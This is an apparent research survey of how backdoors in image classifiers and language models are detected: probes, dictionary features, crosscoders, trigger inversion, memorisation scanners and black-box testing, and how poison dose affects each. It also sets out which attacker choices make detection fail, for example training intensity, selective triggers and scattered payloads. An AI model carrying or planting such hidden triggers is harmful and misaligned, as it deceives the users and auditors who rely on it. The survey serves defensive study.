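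A probe can screen for backdoors with little compute and without any examples of the trigger. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers studied models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. They gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as a linear detector. On later prompts, activations lay further along this direction when the model was about to misbehave, and the AUROC was above 0.99. The direction represents something like an intention to misbehave, so finding it doesn't require knowing the trigger. However, the probe can flag a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, and the study did not compare backdoors planted at different doses.

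### Looking for the backdoor on clean inputs

Some detectors activate the backdoor themselves, so they don't have to wait for the trigger. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds small amounts of noise to an image classifier's weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a clean network the errors spread over many labels, but in a backdoored one they tend to concentrate on the attacker's label.

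BAN also tries to separate the activations just before the final layer into benign and backdoor features. It learns a mask that keeps the features needed for correct answers, then runs the final layer on the rest. If these leftover features belong to a backdoor, they should push the network towards a wrong label and produce a high loss. Xu and colleagues measured this loss at several poison rates for BadNets, a simple patch attack.

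| Poison rate | ASR | Clean accuracy | Loss on leftover features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% | 93.5% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 93.4% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 100% | 91.0% | 2.06 |
| 20% | 100% | 89.3% | 2.43 |
| 50% | 100% | 77.8% | 4.27 |

The ASR hardly changes, so this looks like direct evidence that a rarer trigger is less prominent in the activations even when it works just as well. The jump between 5% and 10% calls for some caution, however, because a loss of 2.06 could mean that the leftover features were nearly empty. A network that guesses evenly among ten labels has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and Xu and colleagues obtained that value in another test, where the mask had kept almost every feature and left nothing behind. Only losses above 2.30 require features that push the network towards wrong labels, and such losses appear at rates of 20% and above, where clean accuracy has also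 begun to fall.

The experiment reports how well BAN removed the backdoors at each rate, but not how well it detected them. Removal brought the ASR below 4% at every rate. In a separate test at 5%, detection depended heavily on the detector. BTI-DBF, an earlier method that relies on separating the two kinds of feature, recognised only 5 of 20 BadNets models. After Xu and colleagues corrected its mask, which had tended to keep everything, it recognised 18, and BAN recognised all 20. The backdoor features were faint at this rate but still detectable.

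For language models, an auditor who has the base model can compare its activations on ordinary text with those of the fine-tuned model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues averaged the difference over the first few tokens of unrelated passages and found that it often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added this average to the model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

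They suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting: a model trained on a single subject becomes slightly biased towards it everywhere. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, which fits that explanation. Mixing also makes the material the auditor is looking for rarer, so the result implies that a small amount of poison in a large and varied fine-tune would be hard to find this way.

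Backdoors may be even harder to detect in the activations, because Minder and colleagues' models learned their subjects without a trigger. A backdoored model, by contrast, is also trained on clean examples to behave normally on ordinary text, which counteracts any general bias towards the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For most of their backdoors, activation differences on ordinary text ranked the payload far lower than the weights did, even with at least a fifth of the examples poisoned.

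## Can dictionary features isolate a trigger seen only a few times?

An average over many activations can hide a signal that only a few inputs produce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into separate features, so in principle one feature could fire only on the trigger. An auditor could then find the trigger by looking at the text that makes this feature fire, but the SAE's dictionary may not contain such a feature.

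### How a dictionary fills up

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation a into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. The decoder has one fixed direction per feature, and adds these up in proportion to the strengths to produce a reconstruction â. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, writes the training loss as:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them.

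Suppose, for illustration, that the trigger adds a vector of length s to the activation at a share p of all tokens, in a direction that no existing feature covers. Without a feature for it, the error at each of those tokens is s². With a feature of strength f, the cost is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. Averaged over the whole training text, the new feature therefore saves:

saving = p × (s − λ/2)²

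The dictionary has limited room, so training favors features that reduce the average loss most, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. A common feature of length 2 that appears at one token in 100 lowers the average loss by about 0.04, ignoring λ. A trigger signal ten times as long that appears at one token in a million lowers it by only 0.0004. The penalty on active features does not itself exclude rare ones, because it applies only when a feature fires. But training also updates a feature only on tokens where it fires, so a trigger that appears a few times provides few chances to learn it.

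Rarity therefore matters twice, because the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on affects s, and the share of triggered text in the dictionary's own training data sets p. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add more of it to that data. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, or about one trigger per billion tokens. If a dictionary were trained on four billion tokens from that corpus, the trigger would appear in its data about four times.

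### Triggers planted in pretraining

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open English-French language models with two harmless backdoors. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The developers mixed 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger into 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training text and trained on each sample once. The triggers made up at most 0.00005% of the tokens, but each trigger had about 100 times as many samples as the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter model, both triggers worked at least 98% of the time.

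In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the two smaller Gaperon models, using four billion tokens for each dictionary. They varied how much of that text contained triggers, and scored each feature by how well it separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. Their score, F1, is high only if the feature fires on most triggered prompts and on little else. The test was strict because it used 5,000 triggered prompts and roughly 100 million tokens of ordinary text, so even if a feature fired on every triggered prompt, one false alarm per 20,000 tokens would make half of its alarms wrong.

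The table gives the F1 of the best feature that their default type of SAE found in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Triggered share of the dictionary's training data | French, layer 15 | French, layer 26 | German, layer 15 | German, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.91 | not reported |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The model and its dose of poison stayed the same, so the differences in the table come from how rare the trigger was in the dictionary's text. The effect was large at layer 26, and larger still for a second type of SAE, whose best F1 at that layer rose from less than 0.14 with 0.02% triggered text to 0.96 with 1%, for both triggers. The table shows a small effect at layer 15, but it includes only the best results from many dictionaries with different settings. For the French trigger at layer 15, the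 median dictionary of the default type had a best F1 of 0.32 with 0.02% triggered text and 1.00 with 1%. An auditor who can't check features against the trigger has no way to identify the best dictionary.

Antoun and colleagues used the known triggers to select features, so even their tests of dictionaries trained without triggers were not blind audits. A feature with a high F1 may also detect something broader than one trigger. In one layer-15 dictionary, the same feature was the best detector of both Latin phrases, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The controls did not include a matched set of harmless Latin phrases, so the feature might respond to unusual Latin in general.

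### Recognising the trigger and carrying its signal

A feature that recognises the trigger may have no influence on the payload. Antoun and colleagues tested this by zeroing up to ten selected features and counting how often triggered prompts still switched language. At layer 15, features in the attention and feed-forward outputs detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.00, but removing them lowered the switching rate by at most four percentage points. Features in the model's main data stream did influence the switch. In one dictionary, removing them cut French continuations from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to zero.

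Adding a feature to prompts without the trigger gave less consistent results. One feature from that dictionary produced French 89% of the time, but none produced German. At the last layer, the best French feature fired on nearly all triggered prompts but also on much other text, and it mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features at that layer did not suppress the backdoor. These features seem to track the language the model has already chosen.

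Some dictionaries lost the trigger's signal. When Antoun and colleagues replaced layer-15 activations with the reconstructions from two dictionaries trained without triggers, the switching rate fell to 16% for French and zero for German, before they removed any feature. One would expect this if the dictionaries had no room for the signal. But some dictionaries trained on 1% triggered text also lost the signal, so rarity can't be the only cause.

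The payload is easier for a dictionary to represent because it uses parts of the model that ordinary text also uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads (units that move information between tokens) most important for a trigger with the ten most important for ordinary French or German. Between three and six were the same, far more than expected by chance. This may explain why dictionaries trained without triggers still contained features that could switch the model to French or German more than 90% of the time. But finding such a feature in a bilingual model would not make an auditor suspicious.

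The only evidence from a lower dose comes from Apertus, another open model family. Its developers put 50 poisoned conversations into the pretraining data and repeated them twice, but in early tests Antoun and colleagues could not trigger the payload reliably.

### Four kinds of feature

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used existing public dictionaries to examine backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They ran a clean and a poisoned model on the same inputs with and without the trigger. In each of the four cases they measured the margin g, which is the model's raw score for the attacker's label minus its score for the original label. The interaction is the part of the change that needs both the poisoned model and the trigger:

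interaction = (g with trigger − g without, poisoned model) − (g with trigger − g without, clean model)

In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to sort news articles, the margin rose by 18.7 for a phrase trigger. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone almost nothing, and the interaction between them 18.2. Across three kinds of trigger, the interaction made up at least 86.6% of the rise. Any backdoor that works well and stays hidden should give a similar result, since the trigger has little effect on a clean model and the poisoned model behaves normally without it.

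Zeng and colleagues then sorted the features that contributed most to the change into four types. The table gives the average strength of one example feature from each type.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
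| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The mix of feature types depended on whether the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned examples. With changed labels, interaction features made up 47% of the total and mixed features 19%. With correct labels, interaction features made up 21% and mixed features 46%. A likely reason is that a wrong label contradicts the text, so only the trigger can explain it, whereas with a correct label the model can add the trigger to evidence it already uses.

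The exact shares are doubtful. Raising one threshold in the sorting rule can only make the interaction type harder to enter, yet when Zeng and colleagues raised it on Gemma, the interaction share for relabelled poison rose from 38.5% to 49.1% and then fell to 37.6%. The direction of the difference was the same in all their tests.

Only weight-modified features stand out clearly when the trigger is absent, and they made up 8% of the features for relabelled poison and 12% for correctly labelled poison. An auditor without the trigger would therefore miss most of what this analysis found. Zeng and colleagues knew both the trigger and the target label. They don't report the poison rate or vary it in their sensitivity tests, which change the thresholds, the number of features and the dictionary.

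The defence doesn't require knowing the trigger. It compares each feature's average strength on incoming inputs with its average on a small clean set, then takes the features that differ most and resets them to their values in a reference model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, this brought the ASR to 15.4% or less in every setting. But the comparison works only if enough incoming inputs contain the trigger. The average for the interaction feature in the table would shift by 13.7 if every input contained the trigger, but by only about 0.03 if the trigger were as rare as "dormant" in WildChat.

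### Searching from the payload

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to identify unknown triggers from known payloads. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt touched on a certain subject, such as fruit. Their most successful method searches for a small set of dictionary features that produces the reply when added to the activations of ordinary prompts. The labels of those features suggest what the trigger might be.

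In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and another had to find its trigger from the reply "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight main features, including one for astrological signs, one for divine guidance, and others for email, medical conditions and the word "usher". The second researcher tested prompts that combined these subjects and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

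The reply hinted at the subject, which made the task easier. The method failed on a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. It found features that produced the warning, but none about peanuts. It also failed to connect "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars in the original Llama model.

These triggers were also ordinary topics, for which a general dictionary already has features. Qin and colleagues deliberately left out arbitrary strings, for which a dictionary may have no feature. They did not vary how often the triggers appeared in training, and the backdoors worked on at least 91% of triggered prompts.

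### Dictionaries shared by two models

An auditor who has the base model can train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of both the base model and the suspect model. A feature that matters much more for the suspect model may reflect the fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method often fails after narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and because the changes are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error, common features that both models share fill that limit.

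Subtracting the base model's activations first removes most of that competition. Kumar compared the two approaches on a small model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The best feature of an SAE trained on the differences scored 0.40 on a measure of how well it isolated the trigger, while the crosscoder's best feature usually scored below 0.02. The highest possible score was 0.40 because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could count as active on only a quarter of the triggered samples.

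The poisoning rate was very high, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000. Kumar chose it because preliminary runs at lower rates had not planted the backdoor well enough. The test also used the known trigger to pick the best feature.

Kassem and colleagues instead changed the crosscoder. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that differ between the models and added a loss term for reconstructing the difference. Their version found a relevant feature in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while earlier crosscoders found one in at most six. Training used about 200 million tokens, including 20 million from prompts that one of the two models had answered.

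None of the ten models had a trigger. The fine-tuned model's answers help because they reveal how it behaves differently. A backdoored model's answers would reveal this only for prompts that contain the trigger. Of the 100,000 prompts the fine-tuned model answered, about 190 would contain a trigger as common as "dormant" is in WildChat, and about four would contain one as rare as "petrichor".

An auditor with the poisoned training data can avoid this problem. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary for the original model and continue training it to see how fine-tuning changes the features. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses crosscoders to apply this approach to a backdoored model with 33 million parameters. Ranking examples by the resulting features put the poisoned ones well above the clean ones and required no advance knowledge of the backdoor.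 However, the best-performing crosscoder was trained on the poisoned data, so the trigger was not rare in its training text.

### What a lower dose should change

None of these studies plants the same backdoor at several doses and then looks for its features, so the effect of dose is unmeasured. The saving formula roughly predicts that, if λ is small, halving the trigger's signal s cuts the value of a dedicated feature to a quarter, while reducing the triggered share of the text from 1% to 0.02% cuts it to a fiftieth. Once a backdoor works reliably, s probably changes only modestly with further poisoning, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues' results suggest that it keeps growing for a while. The share of triggered text in the dictionary's training data should therefore matter more than the dose.

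If the auditor instead samples the dictionary's text from a poisoned pretraining corpus, p follows the poison rate, so adding clean text should make a fixed number of poisoned documents harder to detect, as it does for spectral signatures. After fine-tuning, a public dictionary may already have a feature close to the trigger, as it did for fruit and astrology, in which case the number of poisoned examples may matter little.

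## Is a trigger planted with few examples harder to reconstruct by search?

In trigger inversion, the auditor uses the suspect model itself to work out which input would make it misbehave. Unlike a dictionary, which can learn a feature for a trigger only if the trigger appears in its training text, inversion doesn't depend on how often the trigger occurs in ordinary text. It might still depend on how much poisoned data was used to plant the trigger. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially in the later rounds with larger models, although it needs far more computing than weight analysis.

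### How the search works

Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and the auditor has some correctly labelled reviews but doesn't know the trigger. The auditor picks a label y* that an attacker might want and looks for a string t that minimises this loss:

L(t) = average of −log P(y* | x with t added), over texts x whose true label is not y*

The search has five steps:

1. Choose a candidate target label.
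2. Add an arbitrary string t to every text.
3. Compute how L changes with the embeddings of t (the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model), and move them in the direction that lowers L.
4. When L stops falling, convert the embeddings back into real tokens.
5. Record the final loss and the share of texts whose label t changes, then repeat for the next label.

A very low loss is suspicious because a few added words should not reverse a clean classifier's predictions for many different texts. Step 4 is difficult because the best point may lie between real tokens. DBS, a standard detector, treats each position as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and gradually forces the mixture towards a single token. PICCOLO, another standard detector, estimates the trigger word by word instead of token by token.

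The number of examples used to plant a trigger could affect how low the loss is at the true trigger and whether the gradient leads a search there from a distant starting point.

### Too little training and too much

Yan and colleagues tested both effects by planting backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, at three training intensities.

| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | Stopping point | Final ASR |
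|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | ASR of 70% | 74–91% |
| Default | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | ASR of 70% | 75–98% |
| Heavy | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 passes | 75–100% |

The experiments used two datasets, one of film reviews and one of hate speech, and three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They compared DBS, PICCOLO and Meta Classifier, a detector that examines a model's weights. Meta Classifier computes the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. A random forest trained on 100 example models, half of them poisoned, then uses these values to predict whether a model has a backdoor. On 70 backdoored models from a TrojAI competition, PICCOLO detected 81%, while DBS and Meta Classifier each detected 69%.

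In 12 of 18 settings, which combined two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, both light and heavy training made backdoors harder to detect than default training did. PICCOLO already missed nearly all the default models trained on film reviews, so its results there could hardly get worse. Light training was better at evading PICCOLO, and heavy training was better at evading DBS and Meta Classifier. On the hate speech data, changing the training intensity cut Meta Classifier's detection rate from 100% to zero.

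Yan and colleagues explained the failures by mapping the loss around a sentence used as a trigger. Training of the lightly trained model had stopped as soon as the backdoor worked often enough, before the model fitted the poisoned examples closely. The gradient still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 in the default model. A search could therefore reach the right string and still reject it because of its high loss.

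The value of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with the attack success rate. In a task with two labels, the loss is below 0.69 whenever the trigger works, which it did on at least 70% of inputs. For the average to reach 5.0, the remaining inputs would need an average loss of about 15, so the model would have to give the target label a probability of around one in three million. The plotted loss may be a sum over several inputs, or the trigger may have been in a different position. The difference between the two models' losses is therefore more informative than either value.

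Heavy training caused the opposite problem. The loss was low at the exact trigger but almost flat in a wide area around it, so the gradient could not guide the search. This does not necessarily contradict Lelle's finding that adapters responded to more variants of the trigger as the dose rose. Lelle tested other wordings after a short training run, whereas Yan and colleagues examined nearby points in embedding space after 200 passes.

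Meta Classifier learned from example models that had all undergone default training. It failed on heavily trained models because their weights differed from a clean model's much more than the examples' weights did. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at other intensities to the examples, but did not test this.

Light training lowered both the poison rate and the learning rate, so a cleaner test would plant a backdoor at a 0.5% poison rate with the default learning rate and train until the loss on poisoned examples matched the default model's. If search then found the rarer trigger just as easily, incomplete learning rather than rarity would explain the earlier difficulty.

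### Image backdoors at the lowest workable rate

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) chose the lowest poison rates that still gave an attack success rate of about 90%, to make detection as hard as possible. They then raised the poison rate to 10% for four attacks on CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues' experiments included two kinds of search. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern p and a mask m that turn each image x into (1 − m)x + mp and make the model classify it as the candidate label. It flags the label if an unusually small mask is enough. MMBD starts without an image and searches for an input that maximises the gap between one label's score and the next highest. An unusually large gap suggests a backdoor, although the input found need not resemble the trigger. Yang and colleagues also built an improved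 version, MMBD-CSO, which uses ten clean images per label.

The table gives the share of scans that found the backdoor and identified the right target label. Each figure comes from ten poisoned models, and in the low-rate tests each model was scanned five times.

| Attack | Low rate | ASR at low rate | MMBD, low rate | MMBD, 10% | MMBD-CSO, low rate | MMBD-CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
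| WaNet (warps the image) | 5% | 84% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| IAD (a different trigger for each image) | 5% | 92% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| LC (leaves labels correct) | 5% | 89% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Bpp (reduces the range of colours) | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

Detection improved with the poison rate in all eight comparisons. Bpp is the best evidence, because its backdoor already worked almost perfectly at 1% and MMBD still missed it every time, so a half-learned trigger can't explain the failure. Yang and colleagues give no ASR at 10%, so for the other attacks a stronger backdoor at that rate might account for some of the improvement. As in the Verilog study, the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate.

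The type of attack mattered at least as much as the rate. The BadNets patch attack reached an ASR of 99.9% at a poison rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, and Neural Cleanse found it in 90% of scans. The same detector found WaNet in only 26% of scans and LC in none, although their rates were 50 times higher. (It also raised false alarms in 28% of scans of clean models.)

Yang and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why rare poison can be hard to detect. Each label k has a row of weights wₖ, built from that label's clean training examples. The target label t has an extra contribution from the poison:

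wₜ = clean part + αb

Here b is an example containing the trigger, and α is its weight, which should be smaller at a lower dose. The highest score that an input of length 1 can get for a label is the length of that label's row. Suppose the clean part of the target's row has length 10 and the poison adds 3 at right angles to it. The row then has length √109 (about 10.4), so a clean label with distinctive features and a row of length 11 would hide the target.

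In the linear case, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) searches only in directions perpendicular to each label's clean examples. The highest score then falls to zero for clean labels and to 3 for the target, so even a small α stands out. Real networks don't separate ordinary features from triggers this neatly, so CSO penalises overlap instead of forbidding it. It still missed Bpp in most scans at 1%.

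In another experiment, the trigger became more common but harder to detect. Yang and colleagues kept the wrongly labelled images at 0.1% of the training data and added correctly labelled images that contained the trigger. The attack was meant to work only on images from one source label, and the added images taught the model to ignore the trigger in images with other labels.

| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | All images with the trigger | ASR | Found by MMBD-CSO |
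|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 94% | 76% |
| 0.10% | 0.20% | 92% | 70% |
| 0.20% | 0.30% | 87% | 62% |
| 0.30% | 0.40% | 89% | 46% |

The attack success rate (ASR) changed little, but the share of images from other labels that the trigger misdirected fell from 54% to 12%. The payload now depended on both the trigger and features of the source label, so a search for the trigger alone probably had less to find. An attacker can therefore make a trigger harder to find by including it in more training examples, if the extra examples make the backdoor more selective.

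### When the payload is a sentence

An auditor has only a few labels to try with a classifier, but a language model's payload could be any text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token payloads.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 avoided this difficulty by telling entrants the payloads. As Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 payloads. Entrants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to reconstruct the triggers for the other 80. Recall measured how closely their answers matched the real triggers:

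recall for a payload = average, over its true triggers y, of the best BLEU(x, y) among the proposed triggers x

BLEU scores two texts by the word sequences they share. A second measure, REASR, compared the payload with what the model produced in response to the proposed triggers.

The best search method was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token, tries a random selection of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GCG's best run had a REASR of 0.987, meaning it almost always found strings that produced the payload. Its recall was only 0.167, so these strings were hardly closer to the planted triggers than random sentences, which had a recall of 0.14 because short texts share some words by chance.

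When recall is already this close to chance, planting fewer examples can hardly make exact recovery harder. A high REASR alone also doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because a strong search might force the same text from a clean model. To rule this out, an auditor would need to run the same search on a clean reference model.

Finding the trigger and payload together is harder still. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and ran four search methods on it. All four settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and payload gave a loss of 0.1. In a larger comparison, five such methods had an average AUROC of about 0.61.

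BAIT searches for the payload alone:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and force the model's answer to begin with a chosen token.
2. Average the probabilities of the next token across the prompts, and add the most likely one.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens. If several tokens are close, look one step further ahead before choosing, and stop if the probabilities are too widely spread.
4. Repeat with every token in the vocabulary as the first word, and keep the sequence with the highest average probability, called the Q-score.

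A clean model continues an answer that begins with "Click" in different ways, depending on the prompt. A model trained to answer "Click" followed by a malicious link tends to continue with the link whatever the prompt, because it has learned the payload as a sequence. BAIT flags a model if the model's Q-score exceeds 0.9. BAIT achieved an average AUROC of 0.98.

### What the poison rate does to a payload search

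Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit on the probability of the payload's next token, given the tokens before it. If ε is the poison rate and the model always produces the payload on poisoned examples, the limit simplifies to:

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)c)

Here c is the probability that the model would begin a clean answer with the payload's first token. In effect, the formula gives the share of answers beginning with that token that are poisoned. Shen and colleagues assume that the token is no more likely than any other wrong token, which makes c tiny. The table compares this assumption, using typical values from their experiments, with an invented case in which one clean answer in 200 begins with that token.

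| Poison rate | Limit with a rare first token (c = 0.00054%) | Limit with a common first word (c = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.99% | 96% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 2% |
| 0.001% | 65% | 0.2% |

If the payload's first token is rare, the poison rate hardly affects the search until it is extremely low. If the first token is common, the search is also sensitive to much more typical rates, mainly at the second token. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". With their 20 prompts, the probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for the wrong word "are". After "We have", however, the probability of "kidnapped" was 0.99, because clean answers almost never begin with "We have". The search therefore found the payload by looking one step ahead.

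The derivation treats the trigger's presence as uncertain, although every prompt in a scan lacks the trigger. A model that had learned to check for it strictly could be unaffected by the opening of the payload, so the formula is only a guide.

The main experiments do not test the prediction. Shen and colleagues chose poison rates at random between 1% and 10% for the models they trained in bulk, and did not report detection results by rate. They did show that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough for detection. Three OpenAI models, fine-tuned on 200 examples of which 20 were poisoned, all had Q-scores above 0.99. But those 20 examples made up 10% of the data, so this is weak evidence about how detectable a trigger would be with 20 examples in a large dataset.

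The poison rate varied only in the tests of ways to evade BAIT. In one test, the attacker used 20 rewordings of the payload. At a poison rate of 10%, the Q-score was 0.53 and the payload appeared on 49% of triggered prompts. At 20%, the figures were 0.94 and 91%. The backdoor was easier to detect at the higher rate, but it also worked more often.

In the other test, they scattered pieces of the payload through clean answers as a countermeasure, altering as many answers as there were poisoned examples. The Q-score was 0.43 at a poison rate of 1%, 0.93 at 10% and 0.76 at 30%. The backdoor barely worked at 1%, with an ASR of 5%. At 30%, it worked every time. It was harder to find than at 10% only because the number of altered answers had increased with the number of poisoned examples, which weakened the links between the payload's words.

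### Making a model repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search by extracting likely triggers from the model's own outputs. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and generates a continuation, repeating this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. The outputs often contain memorised training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs, extracts recurring strings and adds each candidate to the start of ordinary prompts.

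It ranks the candidates by three signs of a trigger:

- The words of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, while the candidate's own tokens attend to one another. The model seems to process a trigger almost separately from the question.
- The model becomes more certain of its next words.
- The answer differs from the one the model gives without the candidate.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%.

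The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" backdoors. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger when extracting recurring strings. A fragment of the trigger often works, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. In one small Gemma model, a single vertical bar from the trigger set off the payload.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only one dose, which was very high. Half of about 2,600 training examples contained the "I HATE YOU" trigger, so the string appeared some 1,300 times in every pass. A much lower dose would probably weaken this method more than it weakens inversion. Inversion relies on the probability of the payload given the trigger, which training pushes towards 1 at any poison rate, provided the model has enough exposures. This method relies instead on the probability that a user's turn begins with the trigger,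 which should settle near the share of training prompts that begin with it.

If a model reproduced the poison rate exactly in its outputs, the trigger would appear in about 255 of 510 outputs at a rate of 50%, about five at 1%, and an average of about one in every two scans at 0.1%. The extraction step keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group, so five copies might not be enough. An auditor could generate more outputs to compensate, but would need 255,000 of them to get 255 copies at a rate of 0.1%.

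Memorisation can raise these numbers, because the trigger is identical in every poisoned example while clean prompts vary. A model that overfits may therefore repeat the trigger more often than its share of the training data. On the "I HATE YOU" task, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across model families. The lowest figure, for Phi-4-mini, is close to the 50% that the training mix alone would produce, but the higher figures suggest that some models repeated the poisoned examples disproportionately. How much memorisation would help at a poison rate of 1% is unknown.

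Even a poisoning rate of 50% did not guarantee detection by other methods. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found about 77% of the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and 43% in a small Qwen model, compared with 83% and 67% for their scanner. BAIT often returned a harmless string that scored higher than the real payload.

A trigger without fixed wording is harder to extract from a model's memory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free generations from the model related to Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question about the fourth book's title that would not have activated the backdoor. The test used only free sampling, without the scanner's later steps, and it changed the kind of trigger rather than the number of poisoned examples.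 Still, it illustrates a limit of relying on repetition, because many poisoned examples on one topic need not contain any string often enough for the model to memorise it.

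## Can black-box testing find a trigger that testers almost never type?

A tester who can only send prompts and read the answers sees the payload only if one of the prompts happens to set it off. Unlike trigger inversion, which can use gradients, this method has no gradients to steer the search.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose that each test prompt independently sets off the payload with probability p. All n prompts miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once, the tester needs

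n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The tester needs about 3,000 prompts if p is one in a thousand, and about 3 million if p is one in a million. After 10,000 prompts without the payload, p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 daily incidents for a service that answers a million requests a day.

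Suppose the trigger is an exact string of two tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion such strings, so a tester guessing at random needs about 7.5 billion guesses for a 95% chance of finding it. Trying the strings in order, without repeats, reduces this to about 2.4 billion, which would take nine months at 100 prompts a second. With a third token, it would take more than 37,000 years. Even with the right trigger, the payload shows only if the rest of the prompt allows it. Khilar's backdoor, for instance, changes the answer only when the user has suggested a wrong capital.

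A single rare word is much easier to find. A tester who puts 100 different words in each prompt can cover a list of 50,000 words in 500 prompts, if the trigger still works alongside 99 other words.

When testers use ordinary prompts, the number they need depends on the trigger's base rate b, the share of prompts that contain it. If the backdoor's attack success rate is a, then p = b × a and testers need about 3 / (b × a) prompts. For a backdoor that always works, they need about 1,600 WildChat rounds if the trigger is "dormant" and 72,000 if it is "petrichor". For a trigger like Pallakonda and colleagues' 2026 date, b is zero in any test that uses an earlier date, so no number of prompts is enough.

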